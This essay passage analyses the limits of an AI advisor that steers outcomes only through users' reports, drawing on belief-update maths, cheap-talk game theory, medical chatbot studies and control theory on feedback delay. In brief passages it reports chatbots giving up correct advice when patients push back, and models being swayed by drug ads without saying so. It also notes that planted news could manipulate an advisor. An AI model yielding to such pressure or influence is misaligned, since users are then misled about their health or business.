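b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over every state s the agent might have been in. It gives the probability that the world is now in s′, before the agent accounts for the new observation. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives more weight to states in which that observation was likely, and dividing by Pr(o | a, b) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

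A row of four squares illustrates the update. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot's moves succeed nine times in ten and otherwise take it the opposite way, but it stays put if a wall blocks it. It is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary squares. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its probabilities of being in the first, second and fourth squares become 10, 45 and 45 per cent. After a second move east that also doesn't reveal the goal, they are 10, 16 and 74 per cent. The robot can estimate roughly where it is without seeing anything distinctive, using the directions it tried to move and what it would probably have seen on the way.

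An advisor can reason in the same way, but with two handicaps. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct model of how the world works, whereas an advisor has to estimate both how a user's business behaves and how candid the user is, largely from the same messages. The advisor also knows only what it wrote, not what the user did in response, while the robot knows its own actions.

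### How much "fine" is worth

Suppose an advisor thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a user's project is failing. The user is an optimist who writes "fine" with probability 0.9 if the project is sound and 0.6 if it is failing.

The probability that he writes "fine" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. Failing projects account for 0.18 of that, so after reading the message the advisor should lower the probability of failure from 0.3 to 0.18/0.81, or about 0.22. If he admits to trouble instead, the probability rises to 0.12/0.19, or about 0.63. Bad news from an optimist is much more informative than good news, but he sends it only 19 per cent of the time. Averaged over both replies, his report provides about 0.08 bits of information about the state of the project, and the advisor began with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Collecting one bit would take more than twelve such reports, even if their errors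 were independent.

Usually they aren't. The user who misses the signs of failure this week will probably miss them next week too. Suppose that four in ten of the people with failing projects have no idea that anything is wrong and always write "fine", while the other six know and write "fine" one time in three. A single report from a failing project is still "fine" with probability 0.6. In sound projects, let nine people in ten always write "fine" and the tenth always grumble. The advisor's probability of failure then falls much more slowly than it would if the errors were independent:

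| "Fine" reports in a row | Probability of failure, independent errors | Probability of failure, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

With shared errors, the probability never falls below 0.16, no matter how many times the user writes. By the third report, the advisor has learned nearly everything it can learn from asking "how is it going?"

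Even reports with independent errors don't help if the state keeps changing. Suppose that each month a sound project has a one in ten chance of starting to fail, and that failing projects don't recover. After a report of "fine", the advisor puts the probability of failure at 0.22. A month later it has to add a tenth of the remaining 0.78, which brings the probability back to 0.30. The next "fine" lowers it to 0.22 again. After ten years of monthly "fine" reports, the advisor is no surer of the project than it was after the first.

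The numbers are invented, but a feedback loop that relies on reports this vague won't stabilize much. An advisor does better if it can replace the vague report with a more informative one, which requires knowing what the vague one leaves out.

### What users leave out

Users can't report what they don't know. A founder whose bookkeeper has hidden a tax bill will describe her finances honestly but incorrectly. An advisor can ask her to check the accounts, which delays its advice, but only if it suspects a problem.

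More often the user knows the fact but doesn't see that it matters. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) give the example of somebody who writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 in July 2026, replied with advice about fluids and bland food, a list of warning signs and, at the end, four questions. Hua and colleagues then imagine that the patient reads that far and mentions a "sugar problem", a skipped insulin shot, abdominal pain and breathing that is "kinda weird". Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The patient knew all of this from the start, but a patient who felt too ill to read to the end would have closed the chat and followed the advice about bland food without mentioning any of it.

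The example also contains misleading descriptions. "Sugar problem" could mean insulin-treated diabetes or a fondness for chocolate, and "maybe food poisoning" is a diagnosis, not a symptom. Descriptions of business and family quarrels are probably more misleading, since a user who says that her partner "refused to discuss it" may be describing anything from a slammed door to a postponed meeting.

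Users also hide things, sometimes out of embarrassment and sometimes because they want a particular answer.

### Whether the user followed the advice

An advisor needs to know whether the user followed its advice. The belief update in the POMDP treats the agent's own action as known, but for an advisor, the user's compliance is another hidden part of the state.

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through the online platform Prolific for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*. Sixty-three had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 30 said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and 12 said they had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. These figures are self-reported, and better evidence is scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI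 chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, notes that experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice about symptoms have mostly measured what people intended to do.

An advisor learns less from a result when it doesn't know whether the user followed its advice. Suppose it suggests a new window display to a shopkeeper and thinks the display is equally likely to work or to do nothing. A working display would raise the chance of a better month from 40 to 80 per cent. The shopkeeper reports that the month was no better. If the advisor knows that she put the display up, the probability that it works falls from 50 to 25 per cent. If there was only an even chance that she put it up, the probability falls to 40 per cent.

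Good news is ambiguous too, because four months in ten would have been better anyway. The advisor never sees the same shop in the same month without the display, and the shopkeeper doesn't know what would have happened either. Isolating the effect of advice generally takes a trial with a comparison group, which one user's reports can't supply.

### Users who want a particular answer

Somebody who asks about a rash usually wants the advisor to get it right. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the general point that people whose interests coincide can communicate freely, whereas job applicants will all say they are good if a firm asks them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied cases between these extremes. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. They showed that the sender in effect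 divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth.

Suppose a company uses an AI advisor to set its teams' budgets. A team's real need is equally likely to be anything from zero to £100,000. The advisor aims to match the need exactly, but the team's leader wants £10,000 more. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one they prefer.

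If the advisor took the leader's figures at face value, she would add £10,000 to them. If the advisor expected this and subtracted £10,000, she would add £20,000 instead. The advisor therefore can't rely on exact figures, but it can rely on a rough statement. If she can say only "small" or "large", with the line at £30,000, the advisor recommends the middle of the range she names, which is £15,000 or £65,000. A leader who needs exactly £30,000 would like £40,000, and both budgets miss that by £25,000, so she has no preference. A leader who needs less prefers the small budget, and one who needs more prefers the large budget, so neither has a reason to lie.

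Her message now carries about 0.88 bits, whereas an honest figure to the nearest thousand would carry about 6.6. If she wanted only £5,000 extra, she could credibly use three categories. If she wanted £25,000 extra or more, she could convey nothing. Lecture slides from Columbia University state the general theorem that each such game has a maximum number of categories, and an equilibrium for every number from one up to that maximum. In the one-category equilibrium, the leader talks and the advisor ignores her. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in the original proof in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, but the theorem itself was correct.

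A more intelligent advisor would do no better here, because the model already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. Strategic reporting is therefore harder to overcome than careless reporting. It may be uncommon among chatbot users, though, since a user who can ignore the advice has little reason to lie to get it. Users have more reason to lie when the advisor's answer goes to somebody else, such as an employer or an insurer, or when they want a respectable-looking endorsement of something they have already decided.

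### What people told three chatbots

The best measurement of how much information is lost between users and advisors comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 British adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

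The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read a scenario written as if it were happening to them, decided what to do and named the conditions that led to that decision. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024.

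When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They chose no better than the control group, which had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

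The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. The success rate therefore fell from about 95 per cent to about 69 between the scenario and the model's replies, and then to less than 35 between those replies and the user's answer. Incomplete reports from users probably explain much of the first loss. The second came from users' choices among an average of 2.2 suggested conditions, only a third of them correct. These figures may understate the loss from incomplete reports, because the researchers counted a conversation as successful if a relevant condition appeared anywhere in it.

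Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. One user seems to have withheld facts on purpose to test the model's suggestions against them. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a kind of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

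These participants had every relevant fact in writing. They left facts out because they didn't know which ones mattered or didn't bother to type them. Real patients may also be unaware of some facts or prefer not to mention them. But real patients can notice new symptoms, and they have more at stake than the £2.25 the study paid. When language models played the patients instead, the success rate at naming conditions rose to 60.7 per cent. The simulated patients' scores for each scenario were unrelated to the human participants' scores, which is a good reason to distrust tests of advisors that use simulated users.

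All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Later studies have used other designs, so they don't settle whether a model of late 2026 would close the gap. One suggests that the user's knowledge matters a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. Medical students know better than most people which findings to report and which suggestions to believe.

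### Questions as sensors

An advisor can ask for information as well as receive it. Kaelbling and colleagues treat asking for directions as an action like any other. Their robot weighs the time it takes to ask against the value of the information before it stops to do so.

A well-chosen question can give an advisor as much information as many reports. Suppose the advisor asks the optimist with the doubtful project whether he paid his last two suppliers on time. He may remember this even if he is a hopeless judge of his own project. He will answer "yes" with probability 0.95 if the project is sound and 0.2 if it is failing. A "yes" lowers the probability of failure from 0.3 to 0.08, and a "no" raises it to 0.87. On average, the answer provides about 0.43 bits, more than five times as much as "fine".

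Doctors have long relied on what they are told about a patient. In a 1975 study cited by Hua and colleagues, the diagnosis doctors reached from a referral letter and an interview agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. A trained questioner could therefore learn most of what was needed through words, without a blood test or an X-ray. This is the best evidence that a confined advisor can learn enough through words for some purposes.

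*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of questions asked by an AI, a study run in Google's Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five versions of an agent built on the Gemini model. One version let the user guide the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. Two asked standard medical-history questions, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions. When participants later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether it was among the agent's top five suggestions.

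The four versions that drew out more information were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Those that asked standard questions were right 77.5 per cent of the time and those that chose their own questions were right 72.1 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since all five ran on the same model, the gain came from how the agents conducted the conversation. The result is limited because it relies on diagnoses that participants reported, and only 1,228 of them reported one.

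Hua and colleagues tested whether chatbots ask such questions without special instructions. They wrote four cases that open with a harmless-sounding message but turn out to be risky, and in July 2026 ran them on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. An instruction to ask first reduced this to zero. But in the vomiting case, none of the models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. So the instruction reliably got the models to ask before advising, but was much less successful at getting them to ask the question that mattered. With only four cases, each run once per model, the study demonstrates the problem but is too small to estimate how often chatbots fail.

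*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) proposes that training on text teaches a model to extend what is present but gives it no way to detect what is absent. This explanation fits the vomiting case, where the term "food poisoning" led to a competent reply about food poisoning. It can't be complete, because the agents in the Fitbit study chose useful questions themselves once their instructions required an interview.

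Other studies from 2026 had similar findings. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two agents that led patients through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Google offered the study to 5,960 American adults. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's circumstances. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on a smaller study in which Google's AMIE system took histories from patients before urgent appointments at a Boston hospital. Supervising clinicians had to clarify something in five of the 98 cases and never had to stop a conversation for safety.

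Medicine has an unusual advantage because doctors have spent generations working out what to ask patients. Nobody has a comparable list of questions for a city council campaign or a failing marriage, so an advisor would have to work out from scratch which facts would change its advice.

An advisor can also get good answers and then fail to use them. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes models that stick to a patient's opening complaint when later evidence should change their assessment. Other models are swayed by opinion. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structed test of triage recommendations*, a remark by family or friends that played down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases by nearly 12, with a wide uncertainty range of about 4 to 37. Most of the changes were toward less urgent care.

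Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului*, a Romanian news report on work presented at a 2026 conference, describes how British researchers tested whether chatbots keep to their advice when a patient resists it. The researchers held 700 simulated conversations with five free chatbots about sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. When the patient accepted the advice to see a doctor, the chatbots always kept to it. When the patient insisted that the problem was minor, they kept to it only 64 per cent of the time, with the same medical facts. In a case where the patient had already fallen asleep at the wheel, the figure was 32 per cent. A patient's reluctance is useful evidence about whether he will go to the doctor but very poor evidence about whether he has sleep apnoea, so an advisor that confuses the two is basing its advice on what the user wants.

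### What a connected advisor can read

Connected advisors can avoid many of these problems by gathering information themselves. By late 2026, chatbots commonly search the web, and users can let some of them read their mail, files, calendars, health data or screens. These sources differ greatly in what they reveal.

Web search helps an advisor find public facts, such as the date of a council vote or the side effects of a drug, but it helps much less with private ones. Command R+, one of the three models in the study by Bean and colleagues, searched the internet before answering, and its users still did no better than the control group. The missing fact was usually a symptom that the user hadn't typed, which a web search couldn't find.

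Private records help more, because their errors have different causes from the user's. Suppose the advisor with the optimistic user can read the project's bank account, which shows late payments exactly as often as the question about suppliers would have revealed them. The user has just written "fine", so the advisor puts the probability of failure at 0.22. If the account shows prompt payments, the probability falls to about 0.06. If it shows late ones, the probability rises to about 0.82, despite his message. The advisor learns more from checking the account once than from reading ten cheerful messages that share a bias.

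Records also make lying harder. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. A team leader who has invoices for £60,000 will want to show them. One with invoices for £50,000 will then want to show hers too, so the advisor doesn't assume she has less, and the same reasoning applies to leaders with smaller totals. An advisor that knows everybody has invoices can therefore treat silence as bad news. The reasoning is weaker in ordinary life, since a user may refuse to connect a mailbox simply because she values her privacy.

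Sensors can detect changes that users don't notice. Breda and colleagues matched their agents' diagnoses with more than 500,000 days of data from wearable devices and found that some changes in the body's signals had an odds ratio above 7 for influenza. With an odds ratio of 7, if somebody without such a change had a 2 per cent chance of having flu, somebody with it would have a chance of about 12.5 per cent. That is high enough to justify asking about a sore throat, but too low to diagnose flu. The researchers suggest using such signals to start a conversation about symptoms, so that the advisor needn't wait for the user to ask.

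More sources also give other people more ways to influence the advisor. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 12 models clinical cases, with or without a clearly labelled drug advertisement before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 48 per cent of the time with the advertisement and 35 per cent without it. They mentioned the advertisement as a reason in only 30 per cent of their responses. The advertisements didn't lead them to recommend drugs that lacked supporting evidence, so the answers still looked sensible. A rival who knew that an advisor read the local news could try to influence its advice in a similar way by planting a story there.

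Some facts leave no record in any of these sources. A councillor may have decided to change her vote but tell nobody until the meeting, or she may still be undecided, in which case there is nothing yet to discover. Two business partners can agree in a car park to sell their company. People who know that an AI reads their mail have an extra reason to keep such conversations out of it. A connected advisor may therefore see routine business in great detail and miss the decisions that matter most.

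Even complete records may not reveal causes. Suppose a café raises its prices in the same week that a rival opens next door, and its takings fall by a fifth. The advisor can see the till's record of every sale, as well as the owner's mail and bank account, but all of this is consistent with either the higher prices or the rival having driven customers away. The advisor could suggest going back to the old prices for two weeks as a test, but the owner might lose money, and the rival might cut its prices in response.

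## How delay limits correction

The café owner's two-week price test would give her advisor a result in two weeks at the earliest, and the advisor's next suggestion would also take time to work. The delay that limits steering runs from a change in the world to the effect of the advisor's response to it, and the advisor spends most of that time waiting for other people.

### Where the time goes

The physicist Jens Christian Claussen studied how to control chaotic systems when measurements arrive late. Claussen (2002), in *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems*, adds up three delays in a control loop: the time to measure the system, the time to calculate a correction and the time the system takes to respond. For a confined advisor, the measurement and the response both pass through a person, so the list is longer. Suppose the café's regular customers start drifting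 away to the rival next door. The delay might break down like this:

| Part of the delay | Time |
|---|---|
| The drift shows in the takings | 5 days |
| The owner notices it | 3 days |
| She goes back to the advisor | 3 days |
| The advisor answers | 10 seconds |
| She acts on the answer | 4 days |
| Customers respond | 6 days |

The numbers are invented, but the proportions are probably typical. An advisor that answered instantly would save ten seconds of the three-week total. A more capable advisor could shorten some of the other parts indirectly, for example by suggesting something the owner can do the same evening.

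If a connected advisor reads the till every night and messages the owner in the morning, noticing the drift and raising it take one day instead of six, and the total falls to 16 days. The advisor still has to wait for the drift to show in the takings, for the owner to act and for customers to respond.

### What old news costs

A simple model shows how much damage a given delay does. Let x(t) be the distance of some quantity from its target at step t, and suppose it changes like this:

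x(t+1) = a × x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The factor a is how much an existing error grows or shrinks in one step, u(t) is the controller's correction, and w(t) is a random disturbance, independent from step to step, with mean zero and variance s². A controller that observes x(t) immediately can set u(t) to −a × x(t). This cancels everything except the newest disturbance, so the standard deviation of the error is s.

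Now suppose observations are d steps old, so that at step t the latest one is x(t−d). Applying the rule repeatedly gives

x(t+1) = a^(d+1) × x(t−d) + Σ a^i × u(t−i) + Σ a^i × w(t−i)

where both sums run from i = 0 to d. The controller knows x(t−d) and all its own past corrections, so it can choose u(t) to cancel the first two terms. It can't cancel the last one, because none of those disturbances has affected anything it has observed. The smallest variance that any controller can achieve is therefore

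s² × (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2d))

The square root of this is the smallest achievable standard deviation, given here as a multiple of s:

| Growth factor per step | No delay | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 9.2 | 74 |
| a = 1.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| a = 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

A delay of three steps makes control of the first system far worse but has little effect on the last. When a is greater than 1, uncorrected errors grow, and once the delay is long, extending it by the time an error takes to double roughly doubles the smallest achievable error. When a is 0.5, errors die out without correction, and the standard deviation with no control is 1.15s. Even instant feedback would reduce that by only about 13 per cent, so delaying it does little harm.

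Delay also makes mistaken reports more damaging. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) analyze a person balancing a stick on one hand. They prove that, in the worst case, feedback amplifies measurement errors by a factor of at least e^(pτ), where p is the rate at which the stick's tilt grows and τ is the delay between eye and hand. This minimum doubles each time the delay increases by the time the tilt takes to double. It is the same for a cleverer balancer because it doesn't depend on the brain's decisions.

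With a typical delay of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives a minimum amplification of about 2.6 for a stick 1.5 metres long and about 6.7 for one a quarter of that length. Anyone can check that shorter sticks are harder to balance by trying a broom and then a pencil. If an advisor's feedback delay is long enough for a deviation to double twice, its minimum amplification is four, so careless or biased user reports can do much more harm than if it could respond at once.

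### Reacting to the last known error

Those figures assume a controller that works out what has probably happened since its last observation. People often do something simpler and push back in proportion to the last error they saw. If the error grows at rate r, the correction has strength k and the delay is τ, then

rate of change of x = r × x(t) − k × x(t−τ)

When x changes slowly, x(t−τ) is roughly x(t) minus τ times its rate of change. Putting that into the equation gives

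(1 − kτ) × rate of change of x = −(k − r) × x(t)

The error shrinks if k is greater than r, so that the correction outweighs the growth, and kτ is less than 1, so that the correction isn't too strong for the delay. Both conditions can hold only if rτ is less than 1. An exact analysis allows somewhat stronger corrections in some cases but gives the same limit on rτ.

The doubling time is about 0.69/r, so this kind of correction can work only if the delay is shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. If errors double every five days, the limit is 7.2 days. With a longer delay, a weak correction doesn't stop the growth, and a strong one makes the system swing ever more widely.

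Claussen found nearly the same limit for chaotic systems. He took the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, which Touchette and Lloyd had used to hold the logistic map near a target, and fed it measurements τ steps old. The method failed whenever errors near the target grew by a factor of 1 + 1/τ or more per step. That threshold is 2 for a delay of one step, 1.5 for two steps and 1.25 for four.

In Touchette and Lloyd's simulation, errors very close to the target grew by a factor of about 1.78 per step. The method would therefore work with measurements one step old but not two. In Heninger's three-disk pinball machine, where errors grow at least fivefold per bounce, it would fail with measurements just one bounce old.

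### What a predictive model adds

The method fails partly because its corrections overlap. A controller that can't yet measure the effect of its last correction keeps correcting the same error. *Poincaré-based control of delayed measured systems* (Claussen, 2007) compares two ways to avoid this.

The controller can wait to see the effect of each correction before making the next. This prevents corrections from overlapping, but the error keeps growing during the wait. If the error grows by a factor of 1.78 per step and the measurements are two steps old, each correction has to offset an error that has grown more than fivefold.

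The other remedy is to log every correction. The controller calculates the present state from its last observation and the corrections logged since then, and responds to that. Near the target, this lets the controller cope with any delay and any growth factor. A related method has worked in experiments on a chaotic electronic circuit and a plasma discharge.

With delayed measurements, the system must already be very close to the target when the controller starts. The region in which control can begin shrinks exponentially as the delay grows. If errors grow fivefold per step and measurements are three steps old, the region is about 125 times narrower than with no delay. A chaotic system may eventually enter such a small region by itself, but this could take a very long time, and an advisor to a failing company usually can't wait that long.

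A predictive advisor also needs to know how the system works and what its user has done. Small mistakes in its model of the system become large when the delay is long. Suppose errors double at each step, but the advisor thinks they grow by a factor of 1.9. It sees an error of 1 three steps late and calculates that the error will have grown to about 13 by the next step. The error will actually be 16, so the advisor's first correction leaves an error of about 3, three times the one it saw.

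Even with a perfect model and a perfect log, the controller has no information about disturbances that arise during the delay. If the café's coffee machine broke yesterday and the owner hasn't mentioned it, the advisor can't include the breakdown in today's calculation. The smallest achievable errors in the table above assume a perfect model, so better prediction can't reduce them.

### Steering an epidemic on late reports

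Governments faced this problem during the first wave of COVID-19, when they had to base decisions on reported test results. In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, Casella (2020) fitted a simple model to case numbers from China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom. Most people took a test only after developing serious symptoms, laboratories needed more days to report the result, and governments needed another two to four days to choose and carry out measures.

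Casella puts the overall delay at 9 to 12 days. In the weeks before the lockdowns took effect, after growth had slowed somewhat, cases doubled every 4.3 to 5.8 days. The delay was therefore between 1.7 and 2.8 doubling times, above the limit of 1.44 in all four countries.

One strategy, mitigation, was to let the virus spread along a planned path and tighten or loosen restrictions to keep hospitals from filling up. Casella applied a standard engineering safety margin, under which feedback may at most double the effect of a disturbance. The delay then has to be less than about 0.225 doubling times, or just over a day if cases double every five days. He concluded that, with the actual delays, governments could safely fine-tune the epidemic only while each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would have raised that limit to about 1.2. He notes that no theorem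 rules out every possible policy, but he had also made the very generous assumption that governments knew exactly how well each measure worked. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that control becomes unstable when the feedback delay is too long compared with how long people remain infectious.

The other strategy, suppression, worked despite the delay. A lockdown strong enough that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average makes the process stable, so the outbreak shrinks without precise adjustment. But governments had to act long before the situation looked serious. According to Casella, recorded active cases peaked at about eight times their level at the start of lockdown in Italy, and about ten times in France. A government that waited until half its intensive-care beds were full would have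 needed several times as many beds as it had.

Better measurement could have shortened the delay. *Using random testing to manage a safe exit from the COVID-19 lockdown* (2020) proposed testing a random sample of the population every day, which would measure the growth of infections without waiting for people to fall ill and seek a test. An advisor connected to a café's till has a similar advantage over one that waits for the owner to complain.

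With the café's three-week loop, correction in proportion to the last known error can work only if errors take more than about 15 days to double. Casella's safety margin raises that minimum to about 93 days, or 71 days for the connected advisor's 16-day loop. On these figures, a confined advisor might manage a slow loss of customers, but it couldn't fine-tune the response to a rumour whose audience doubled every week.

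### Whether speed, prediction and force can replace one another

One critic of the pinball example argued that speed, prediction and force can substitute for one another. A very fast controller can manage with crude predictions and weak pushes, while a slow one can compensate with better predictions or stronger pushes. If this is right, an extremely intelligent advisor might overcome its delays by predicting well.

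Greater initial precision can partly compensate for delayed correction. Suppose errors double every five days and there are no new disturbances. An initial error of 1 per cent of the largest tolerable error takes 33 days to reach that limit. Reducing the initial error to 0.1 per cent extends this to 50 days, so a tenfold gain in precision adds about 17 days before correction is needed.

An advisor that can correct the course every week can start with an error as large as 38 per cent of the tolerance. If it can correct only every 30 days, the initial error must be below 1.6 per cent of the tolerance, which might be achievable. If it can correct only once a year, the error must be below about one part in ten thousand billion billion of the tolerance. In a system like this, precision can therefore make up for a delay of a few weeks but not a year, and it doesn't protect against disturbances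 that arise between corrections.

The force needed to cancel an error also grows with delay. It doubles every five days, so waiting ten days requires four times the force and waiting 33 days about a hundred times. Some controllers have more force than they need, but if a controller reacts in proportion to the last known error, extra force can't compensate for a delay of more than 1.44 doubling times, because it only makes the swings larger. The lockdowns succeeded by using force differently, to change how the epidemic grew.

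A confined advisor can act only as forcefully as its users are able and willing to act. Stronger measures also tend to take longer. A café owner can change a sign in an afternoon but needs months to move to another street. Using a stronger measure to make up for a delay may therefore lengthen it.

Experiments on steering also suggest that extra information does little to make up for delay. *WheelCon* (2018) describes a computer game in which players turn a steering wheel while the researchers delay or coarsen what they see or do. Errors rose linearly with the delay, while finer information improved performance only up to about five bits. A linear rise is slower than the exponential growth in an unstable system, and is what one would expect if errors persist but don't multiply.

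*Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019) divides players' errors into two additive parts, one caused by delay and the other by limited information, so removing one leaves the other unchanged. The nervous system handles both by combining layers. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) models a cyclist as slow, accurate vision that plans the route and fast, crude reflexes that deal with bumps. An advisor might divide the work with its user in a similar way.

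### Why short forecasts can be enough

A person who can change course later has less need to see far ahead. In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) examined how much forecasts at different ranges are worth to someone who can keep adjusting. In their model, set out in a working paper with the same title (Millner and Heyen, 2018), a decision-maker picks a number each period and loses more money the further it is from that period's best choice. Changing the number also costs her money, in proportion to the square of the change. A single jump of ten units therefore costs as much as a hundred separate one-unit changes, which gives her a reason to prepare early.

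Millner and Heyen modeled a decision-maker who receives forecasts of all future periods in every period. To compare the value of these forecasts, they gave her a hypothetical fixed amount of accuracy to divide among them. She put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and almost none into those more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment was very expensive and the distant future very uncertain. Accurate short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones because each distant period eventually comes within their range.

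This gives the feedback reply precise support from outside engineering, though it applies best to decisions that people can revise. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, contrasts such decisions with those of farmers, who choose their crops once and can't change them if the weather turns out badly.

The model's decision-maker gets new forecasts every period and acts on them immediately, but an advisor with a three-week loop can't use a forecast of next week's trade, because that week will be over before its advice takes effect. It needs forecasts that reach at least three weeks ahead. The longer the delay, the more an advisor has to rely on long-range prediction, which feedback was supposed to make unnecessary.

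Millner and Heyen also assume that the decision-maker doesn't influence the conditions she is adapting to. They say their conclusions apply less well to large organizations whose actions change those conditions. Steering is an attempt to change conditions, so the model is better evidence about a shop adapting to a new law than about a campaign trying to get the law passed.

### People who order too much beer

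People handle delay badly even when the task is simple. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied players of the Beer Distribution Game, who manage stocks in a simulated supply chain from brewery to shop. Players try to order stock in a way that keeps costs down, but their orders take time to arrive. In the study, orders and stocks swung widely, and people played far from optimally.

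Sterman explains the main mistake with the example of a hungry man in a restaurant. If the man ignores the meals he has already ordered, he will order another each time the waiter passes, because he is still hungry. He stops when the first meal arrives, but by then the kitchen is preparing several more.

The same thing happens to a shopkeeper who wants 100 crates in stock and has 60. Suppose she reorders what she sells each week, and delivery takes four weeks. If she also orders the missing 40 crates every week until the first extra delivery arrives, she places that order four times. The first delivery brings her up to 100 crates, and the other three leave her with 220. If she had subtracted the crates already on their way, she would have ordered the 40 only once.

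Sterman proposed a rule in which players order enough to replace expected sales, plus part of the gap between desired and actual stock and part of the gap between desired and actual orders in transit. The rule explained players' behaviour well. Players gave too little weight to the orders in transit, and most blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused, which kept them from looking for the real problem.

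Later studies ruled out some simpler explanations for the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each step back along a supply chain. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) reports that the effect persisted even when all the players knew how likely each level of demand was. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, which surveys a series of these experiments, also found that players gave too little weight to orders in transit. It suggests sharing sales and stock data along the chain and shortening the delays.

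Claussen's controller with a log avoids this mistake. An advisor could in principle do so too, since the subtraction is easy, but it would need to know about every order its user had placed. If a user writes every Monday that the shelves are still half empty and doesn't mention last week's order, the advisor may recommend the same order again.

Central banks work with much longer delays. Sterman lists the Federal Reserve's management of the money supply among the tasks with the same structure as his game. Economists since Milton Friedman have described the lags of monetary policy as long and variable, and central bankers commonly expect a change in interest rates to take a year or more to fully affect inflation.

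Variation in the delay also makes results hard to interpret. If inflation is still high six months after a rise in interest rates, the rise may have been too small, or it may not have worked yet. A central bank can't allow for the remaining effect without knowing roughly when it will arrive. That is one reason central banks rely on inflation forecasts and often move rates in small steps. They do this with large staffs and far better data than any user is likely to give an AI advisor.

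### Which advice caused the result

Delay also makes it harder to learn from results. If every suggestion took effect overnight, an advisor could judge each one by comparing the day before with the day after. When effects take weeks, several suggestions are usually in progress at once, and an improvement could come from any of them.

Suppose an advisor makes a new suggestion to the café owner every Monday, and each one takes between two and six weeks to have an effect. If trade improves in week 10, the cause could be the suggestion from week 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. Even if exactly one of them worked and nothing else changed, the advisor would need about 2.3 more bits of information to identify it among the five equally likely candidates.

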